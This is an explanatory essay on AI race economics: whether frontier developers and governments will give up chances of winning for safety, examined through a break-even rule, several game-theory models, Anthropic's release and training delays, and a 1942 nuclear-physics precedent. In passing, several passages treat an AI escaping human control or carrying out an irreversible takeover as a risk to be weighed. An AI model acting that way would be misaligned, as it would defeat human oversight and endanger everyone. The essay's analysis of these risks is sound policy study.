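# Whether AI companies and governments will give up some chance of winning the AI race for a better chance of a good outcome

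## The choice that developers and governments face

An *AI race* is a competition in which companies or states gain by developing more capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals. Testing an AI system, securing it against theft and learning to control it take time, and a developer that takes that time may fall behind one that doesn't. *Restraint* means giving up speed, a release or a capability for the sake of safety. A *good outcome* means that advanced AI arrives without catastrophe or loss of human control, whoever builds it. Restraint can make one developer's AI safer but also make it more likely that a less careful developer develops advanced AI first.

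Only a handful of companies build *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, listed them in a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, perhaps Meta and xAI, and possibly the Chinese company DeepSeek. Amodei more recently estimated, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A developer's *lead* is the time by which it is ahead of the next developer.

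The United States and China also compete as states, though perhaps not with equal determination. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as evidence of the American mood. They judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

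A *decision-maker* is a person or body able to slow or stop an AI programme, such as a chief executive, a board, a head of government or a regulator. Owning shares does not guarantee that power. A week before Anthropic's stock market debut, Olson (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* that the company wanted investors' money without giving them much say. Governments can overrule companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two models that Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to them, as Masnick (2026) reported on Techdirt.

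### What winning can mean

The most obvious reward for a company is profit, followed by a lasting market position. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), doubt that a company can secure such a position, because customers switch between models on cost and convenience, and knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson allow one possible exception, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. Later events have made this exception harder to dismiss. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks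 about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI. But a rival that uses AI in the same way also speeds up, so faster progress does not necessarily lengthen a company's lead.

For governments, the prize is more often military. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) traces the case for racing to the assumption that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage over every state without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a broader term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning superiority great enough for complete world domination. The assumption matters because it gives the race an end. Without it, the losers can catch up, and coming second is much less frightening. Arbel and Tokson see no end to a race in military AI unless one side conquers or permanently disables the other.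 Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races between the United States and China, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. A country can lead in one race while trailing in another.

Some competitors want to win to influence how AI turns out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can do more than a follower to move the others towards safer practice, and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. On this view, leading is a means to safety, so a developer can cite safety as its reason for refusing restraint.

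The winner gets any of these prizes only if it keeps control of the AI it has built. Rendall and colleagues stress that at most one party can win a race to superintelligence, and that the AI might escape control, leaving no human winner.

### What restraint costs

A developer that shows restraint can lose revenue or fall behind in the race. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 mostly cost it revenue. The company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. Amodei said the sanction affected a small fraction of the business, in an interview with The Economist that appears in Mint's *Anthropic’s boss apologises for bashing Pentagon—but still plans to sue*. A loss that small does not delay the next model. The dispute therefore shows that a company will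 forgo money on principle, but not whether it would let a rival overtake it.

Amodei mentions both kinds of loss when he writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The second is the one that matters for the race. Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could reduce revenue and "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line quoted in a sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Losing revenue can eventually slow a company's progress, since revenue pays for chips and researchers. But a company can also lose ground in the race without losing revenue, as when it postpones a training run while its existing products go on selling.

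More testing is the form of restraint that sets a developer back least. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release models and Amodei was closing a funding round, but he ordered further tests. After nearly a week the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. Anthropic had prepared for such a case in its *safety framework*, its published policy on the precautions it will take as its models reach stated capabilities. Under this policy, staff were to weaken a model or postpone its release if they could not put the required safeguards in place at once.

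If a developer delays a release, customers may go elsewhere, but the developer can still use the model in-house, including to build the next one. Delaying training for the same length of time sets the developer back further, because it loses that benefit too. A week lost in *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, pushes back everything that follows. A long release delay can still easily set a developer back more than a short training delay. In 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months and later postponed a pretraining run by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

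Stopping means giving up the race altogether unless the others stop too. Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice this in time and then act on it. *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that a competitor with no prospect of winning may give up almost nothing by stopping, since it might as well lose in a world with a lower risk of AI takeover.

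Helping a rival is the largest concession, because it strengthens the other side as well as giving up one's own advantage, but it can still be rational. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a formal study of competition between states, works out when a leader would share some of its discoveries with laggards to give them less reason to race.

How far any of these steps would set a developer or government back in the race depends on who else takes them. *Unilateral restraint* means holding back whatever rivals do. *Conditional restraint* is a promise to hold back only if rivals do the same, and a *common rule* is one limit that binds every competitor, by agreement or by law. A common rule that slows everybody equally does not change who is ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington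 in 2026 to back an international framework for slowing development, arguing that competitive pressure keeps any single company from slowing alone.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a developer cares only about whether the outcome is good. Let *w* be its chance of winning the race, *g* the chance of a good outcome if it wins, and *r* the chance of a good outcome if a rival wins. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

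*wg* + (1 − *w*)*r* = *r* + *w*(*g* − *r*).

The first term on the right, *r*, is the chance of a good outcome if the rival were certain to win. The second, *w*(*g* − *r*), is the developer's chance of winning multiplied by how much more likely a good outcome is if it wins than if the rival does. Caution lowers *w* and raises *g*. If *r* stays fixed, caution improves the overall chance of a good outcome when it raises *w*(*g* − *r*).

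Take a developer that can race, with *w* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.7, or be cautious, with *w* = 0.45 and *g* = 0.85. It gives up 15 percentage points of winning for 15 points of safety. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the rival:

| Chance of a good outcome if the rival wins (*r*) | Overall chance if the developer races | Overall chance if it is cautious | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.6575 | Caution |
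| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.52 | Equal |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.4925 | Racing |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.3825 | Racing |

Caution cuts the chance of winning by a quarter, so the margin *g* − *r* has to grow by more than a third to make up for it. Against the fairly careful rival in the first row, the margin grows from 0.2 to 0.35, a 75% increase, which is more than enough. When *r* is 0.2, it grows from 0.5 to 0.65, a 30% increase, which is slightly too little.

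The bottom row also describes someone who values only a good outcome that they bring about themselves, and who therefore sets *r* to zero however careful the rival is. A company that wants only its own profit reasons this way, and so does a government that regards any world led by its enemy as lost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate self-interested arguments for racing from moral ones for a related reason. The moral argument holds only if one's own victory would be much better for the world than the rival's, which in the rule means that *g* is much larger than *r*.

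Most people put some value on a rival's good outcome, but less than on their own. The 2018 post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* has an earlier version of the rule that values a rival's safe AI less than one's own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly uses a formal model with a payoff of 1 for winning safely and a smaller payoff for losing safely. In the example, if *v* is the value of a rival's good outcome as a fraction of one's own, then *v* times *r* replaces *r*. Against the rival with *r* = 0.5, the developer is now cautious only if *v* is above one half. Two leaders who agree on every probability could therefore choose differently because they value a rival's good outcome differently.

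The 2018 post also considers a rival that is more careful than the developer. Then *g* − *r* is negative, so each extra point of *w* does harm, and the developer should shift effort from speed to safety. In another case, the rival is reckless and well ahead, and the developer can reach an even chance of winning only by becoming just as reckless. Matching the rival's recklessness would be pointless, because either side's victory would then be equally dangerous. A reader who corrected the post's algebra showed that, if the trade-off is linear, the developer should cut corners only until its chance of winning reaches one quarter.

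*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the most extreme position. It puts the chance of a good outcome near zero whoever builds superintelligence. If *g* and *r* are both close to zero, winning the race barely changes the chance of a good outcome, and restraint is worthwhile only if it stops everyone.

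The rule's weak point is its assumption that *r* is fixed, since a rival under less pressure may take more care. In the example with *r* = 0.2, racing is better by less than one percentage point. If the developer's caution raised *r* to 0.22, caution would be better, at 0.5035 to 0.50. The 2024 post *An AI race with China can be better than not racing* shows how much this matters. Its simulation assumes that the average chance of catastrophe is 10% if the United States wins a race, 20% if China wins one, and 15% if the United States stays out, in which case China is certain to develop the technology first. On these inputs, racing is better than staying out, but worse than campaigning for a joint international project once that campaign has a 20% chance of success. Readers objected that races favour competitors who put less effort into safety, and that the simulation ignores how each country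 responds to the other. Both objections concern the numbers for a world without a race, which are the hardest to estimate.

### "Competition" and "caution"

People seldom write such sums down, and tend to start from one part of the problem. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic, named the two usual starting points in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), a post on his blog, Cold Takes. The "competition" frame is about which governments and companies will be first to benefit from AI that can automate scientific and technological progress. The "caution" frame is about how that AI will arrive, on the view that many of the worst outcomes come from developing it too fast or too carelessly. In the terms of the rule, the competition frame concerns *w*, and the caution frame concerns *g* and *r*.

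The frames recommend different and sometimes contradictory actions. Someone who thinks in terms of competition may try to speed up a company whose leaders seem wise, or a country that is less authoritarian than its rivals. Someone more cautious would rather build trust between the great powers and discourage governments and investors from spending heavily on AI research. In 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". The same year, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios reported both remarks in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

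Karnofsky expected the competition frame to get more weight than it deserves. He argued that people are more stirred by helping the good side beat the bad side than by avoiding an impersonal disaster, and that they are too sure which side is good. Speeding up one's own project is also lucrative and exciting, while AI with goals of its own sounds like science fiction. These are reasons to suspect a bias, but the competition frame could still be right. Karnofsky gave serious weight to both competition and caution, and noted that they can overlap. For example, a cautious person might favour moving fast now so that one country gains a big enough lead to slow down later.

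He thought the choice between them depended largely on how hard *alignment* is, meaning building AI that does not pursue its own objectives against human interests. People working on long-term AI risk disagreed widely about the danger. In an informal survey sent to about 117 of them, some put the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%.

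By 2025 Karnofsky was also stressing the attitudes of the other competitors in the race. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that too many of them do not believe in the risks and do not want to slow down. He said they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily. If he is right about them, *r* is low and one company's withdrawal would do little to raise it.

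## How the prize and the shared danger shape the incentive to race

The break-even rule assumes a rival's level of care is fixed, but a team that sees its rival cutting corners may have to do the same or lose. Researchers usually work out where this leads with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

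### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race model that several later models build on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so taking precautions makes it less likely to win. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

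A team's *enmity*, *e*, is how much it minds a rival's victory. The team values a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, which is *v* in the break-even rule. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win with an AI that works with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard values that at *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

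*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leading team can maintain a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, where *d* is its lead and *e* is the enmity between teams. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can maintain complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. The laggard could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but that would be worth slightly less to it than the leader's victory, which it values at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With enmity at 1, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 to reach the same safety level, so reducing enmity can improve safety as much as a much longer lead.

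If the two teams are equally capable, *d* is zero and neither takes any precautions unless they have no enmity at all. This is worrying because the leading American AI companies are only months apart. But the model measures a lead by how much safety the leading team can add without losing it, and nobody knows how to convert months into that measure.

Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what each team knows. The table shows results from their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

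| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, partly because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. More surprisingly, giving teams information about their rivals also makes it more dangerous. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows it will lose unless it cuts its precautions. Without that information, a team that cut its precautions would be taking a risk that may well make no difference to who wins.

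Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, publishing every team's capabilities can be safer than having each team know only its own. And when teams know only their own capabilities and these vary widely, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks in that case and they are less likely to win against more rivals. The paper mostly suggests reducing enmity or the number of teams, through building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

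### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar conflict in months and percentages. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Several identical labs go through this period. Each spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses what share to spend on making its AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a large commercial prize. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win the prize.

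Delay gives safety research more time, so each new level of capability is less dangerous when a lab reaches it, but it also means more months of living with dangerous models. In the main scenario the first effect is larger, so an extra month of delay lowers the *cumulative hazard*, the total danger added up over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of *H* corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−*H*), so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75%. A month of delay worth 1% lowers *H* by 0.01.

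A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the hazard removed exceeds

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later. This is not the *r* of the break-even rule. The contest sensitivity, *k*, measures how strongly the prize depends on finishing early, and *p* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a *k* of 7.5% a month and a *p* of one half. At that *k*, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

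When all three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. A one-month head start raises a lab's chance to 35%, a relative increase of 5%. Since the prize makes up half of the lab's expected payoff, that payoff rises by 2.5%. Getting the payoff a month earlier is worth another 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%. The extra speed endangers all three labs, but each lab counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total. Under the formula, the hazard therefore has to reach three times 2.75%, or about 8.3% a month, before the lab will give up the head start.

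The *hazard externality* is the danger that a lab's speed imposes on the other labs and that the lab leaves out of its own calculation. A common rule removes this externality because the labs decide together and count all of the danger. It also removes the contest, since a lab that slows down along with everyone else loses no ground. The discount rate is then the only reason left to hurry, so the labs should accept another month of delay if it removes more than 0.25% of hazard. That threshold is 33 times lower than a racing lab's.

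| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs compete, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule that cuts the risk to 6% almost completely stops capability research. It is easier to imagine a government adopting a rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year, but that rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

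The prize speeds up the labs only to the extent that finishing early helps them win it. If customers switch easily and knowledge leaks, as Arbel and Tokson argue, *k* is small. Halving *k* cuts the labs' research share to 8% and the risk to 49%. Doubling it raises the research share to 95%, the maximum possible, shortens the takeoff to 14.6 months and raises the risk to 81%. It therefore matters a great deal whether company leaders believe first place lasts, even if they are wrong.

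Gan also considers an extreme case in which all labs publish their capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves every lab forward, so labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. In practice, publication would fall well short of this. Labs would keep some research private or release it late, and foreign competitors would also read what they published.

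### What one lab achieves by holding back alone

Gan also uses the model to estimate the effect of unilateral restraint, holding one of the three labs at a low research share and letting the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if a common rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
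| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even if one lab almost stops, the risk falls only from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. Most of that 18-point drop comes from the lab's own slowdown, because in the model each lab accounts for a third of the danger. If the rivals carried on exactly as before, the risk would still fall to about 61%, so their response lowers it by only another four points.

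Rivals might even speed up in response to restraint. When the restraint is small, whether they speed up or slow down depends on how large the prize is compared with the business that every surviving lab keeps. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times as large as that business and speed up if it is less than three times as large. In Gan's main scenario, it is exactly three times as large.

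Under the model's formulas, a lab that holds back alone would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to roughly 1%. Its expected payoff would fall by only about a fifth, because it would be much more likely to survive. A lab that wants profit would still refuse to hold back, but one that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would give up nearly all of its chance of winning to raise the chance of survival from 25% to 43%.

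### How far to trust the numbers

The main inputs come from an example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), in which a group of AI forecasters proposed ways for the American government to slow AI development. To illustrate one proposal, they assumed three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation could cut to about 40%. They gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan likewise presents the results as a scenario rather than a forecast.

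Gan's results change considerably if the danger is smaller. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a racing lab's hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. The common rule then lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario. If the danger at full speed is 10%, a month of delay is worth so little that labs would spend at least half of their computing power on capability research even with no prize for speed. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates of the danger are between 5% and 10%. Respondents were not asked about a full-speed takeoff, so these estimates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that many people in the field might not see enough danger to slow down, whatever their rivals did.

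Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chooses the value of *k* that makes this an equilibrium. The model therefore cannot prove that the prize drives labs to race, but it does show that impatience and the hazard externality are not enough to explain racing at that level. In the main scenario, those two factors together justify refusing a month of delay only if the month would remove less than 0.75% of the hazard, while labs that race at 50% refuse months that would remove 8.3%.

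The share of the danger attributed to the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all of the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the labs' disregard for part of the danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect triples the weight of everything it gains from speed, including the prize. It therefore makes little sense to call either one the real cause, and a policy that weakened either would help a lot.

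Fixing safety research at 5% of computing power is also a strong assumption. In the model, serving customers adds nothing to a lab's final payoff, so a lab free to choose would move the computing power it uses for customers into safety research. Gan tests the assumption by forcing every lab to devote 25% to safety. The labs then put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Labs also speed up if safety research becomes a quarter more productive, because safer technology makes speed less dangerous. The risk then falls from 75% to 66%, rather than to the 63% it would reach at an unchanged pace. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

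The most important assumption may be that time makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not build up over time, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous AI systems, and labs would have no reason to slow down even under a common rule. If safety research needs the newest AI systems more than it needs time, the case for delay is weaker than it appears in the model.

### The number of competitors

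With two labs in Gan's model, the hurdle for accepting a month of delay is 5.0%, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. The hurdle rises to 8.3% with three labs. With four, it is 10.6%, the labs race as fast as they can, and the risk is 81%. Each new lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the danger that each lab counts. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given research share. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

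Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors in a different way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

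They also find a critical market size above which a firm should expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article by the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026). Other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The article suggests that this helps explain why some AI company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. A leader in this position could sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down without one.

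The critical size also affects whether giving firms more resources, such as chips, makes AGI safer or more dangerous. More resources for each firm always bring AGI closer. They can also make it safer in a market with few firms, because each firm can do more safety research alongside its capability work, but they make it more dangerous in a crowded market. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry of two or three firms, though it would still delay AGI.

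Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about what one firm can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, if a company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and they can all end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow when one lab restrains itself heavily, but only from 50% to 35%. Self-interested rivals don't fully match a leader's restraint in either model, but the models differ on whether the partial response is large enough to make restraint worthwhile. That depends on the size of the prize, the number of firms, and whether rivals believe the commitment.

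### Whether more danger means less racing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that even firms that care only about profit can stop racing once the danger is great enough. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed, and sets the capability threshold below which AI is safe. Whenever the more advanced firm is above that threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival becomes more capable.

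Suppose a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits at rate *a*, its rival's full-speed progress lowers them at rate *b*, and safety research moves at a fraction *q* of the firms' top speed. Each firm's profits then grow faster by (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*) if both race than if both keep to the safety threshold. When the rate of disaster is below this figure, both firms do better by racing, and any arrangement to keep to the threshold together fails.

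Above that figure, both firms would prefer to pace. But a firm whose rival will race whatever happens gives up growth of (1 − *q*)*a* by pacing and gets no restraint in return, so racing is also an equilibrium as long as the rate of disaster is below (1 − *q*)*a*. Which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Above (1 − *q*)*a*, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

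An example shows how large the danger has to be to deter racing. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits by 30% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 20% a year, and safety research advances at half of the firms' top speed. The firms then race if the risk of disaster above the threshold is less than 5% a year, even though a risk close to 5% would be extraordinary in any other industry. Between 5% and 15%, they may race or pace. Endless racing is ruled out only above 15%.

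In the middle range, the loss from slowing down alone can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, earns only 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. A decision-maker with a modest concern for people outside the company might accept that loss. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they gave some weight to society's losses.

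*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes the same pattern in a game designed to study how people behave in AI races. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium is for everyone to be unsafe when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and for everyone to be safe when it is above about 92%. Between those values, both outcomes are stable.

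In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may race past the safety threshold for a time before it pauses, even when the danger is high. If safety research is already far behind, waiting for it to catch up would mean so much lost growth and continued exposure to the danger that the leader may never pause. Companies that plan to race now and slow down when the danger is clearer could therefore find that slowing down is no longer worthwhile.

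Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. A firm in Tan's model decides whether to deploy advanced AI before its rival does. Since a catastrophe would harm the firm equally whoever caused it, the danger cancels out when the firm compares going first with going second. This creates a "suicide region" in which firms deploy even though they expect a loss. The worse the catastrophe would be, the larger this region is. Tan argues that nations would likewise prefer a slim chance of surviving as the winner to certain doom as the loser. Possible remedies include sharing the prize, which makes going first less attractive, and legal liability, which puts the risk back on whoever deploys unsafe AI.

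The papers disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a competitor can reduce the danger by slowing down. Tan's result follows if a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, because a firm then gains no safety by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down keeps the most advanced AI closer to the safety threshold, at least until its rival catches up, so greater danger is a reason to slow down. Gan's model falls in between, because each of its three labs controls a third of the danger. If Gan had assumed, as Fudenberg and Koh do, that only the most advanced lab creates danger, one lab dropping out of a level race would not have directly reduced it.

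Leaders therefore have more reason to hold back than followers, if the rest of the field is some way behind. A leader with a rival close behind is closer to Tan's situation, since the rival would soon build the same system. The more competitors there are near the front, the harder it is for any one of them to believe that its restraint will make the world safer.

The models also differ on how information affects the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that the danger comes from secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases an AI model, it can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, pacing may then last only if the delay between building an AI model and releasing it is short. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten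 that delay.

The difference comes from timing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once, so they can't watch a rival and react. A team that learns a rival is close learns only how much safety it must give up. Over months or years, a firm that can watch its rival can also slow down when the rival does and speed up if the rival cheats. AI companies can react to one another, so the later paper's result is the better guide to their behavior, except perhaps in the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough.

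*Racing to Ruin* examines when firms will stop racing for good. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. If they learn too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium. But learning faster does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Whether firms race also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being the kind that never stops, and they consider a case in which both would stop at once if each were sure the other was not that kind. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster, even if both suspicions are wrong. When trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or never. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

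## What leaders believe about the danger and about their rivals

Most models of AI races assume that competitors know how likely a catastrophe is and how much they would mind losing, but real decision-makers have to guess both. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, combines the two guesses into one ratio, the risk of catastrophe a competitor will accept for each additional percentage point in its chance of winning.

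Suppose a leader values victory at 100 and catastrophe at 0, and is considering a project with a 50% chance of winning. Without the project, the rival is certain to win, without catastrophe. If the leader values the rival's victory at 90, the project is worth a risk of catastrophe of up to about 6%. If the leader values it at 75, the limit rises to 17%. If the leader values it at 50, the limit is 50%, so the leader would accept a project with an equal chance of victory or catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials who share the attitude of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

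### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

American physicists briefly faced an extreme version of this choice in 1942, early in their work on the atomic bomb. At a meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the whole atmosphere might burn. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, went to Michigan to discuss the problem with his superior, Arthur Compton. Sandia's *Early Thermonuclear Weapon Development* (1969) dates the visit to July 1942.

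In his 1956 memoir, Compton recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. Polborn points out that, taken literally, this puts the ratio at zero, because no chance of victory would justify any added risk. Three years later, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article. For a project with an even chance of deciding the war, that threshold would put a Nazi victory at about 99.9994 on the scale above. Compton could have reached such a figure even if he thought Nazi rule intolerable, as long as he thought extinction was incomparably worse.

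The preference is better documented than the threshold, because it appears in Compton's own book. But he wrote it 14 years after the event, when his side had won the war and the feared ignition had not happened. The threshold comes from an interview by Buck, who had no scientific training. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Philip Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations match the memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place.

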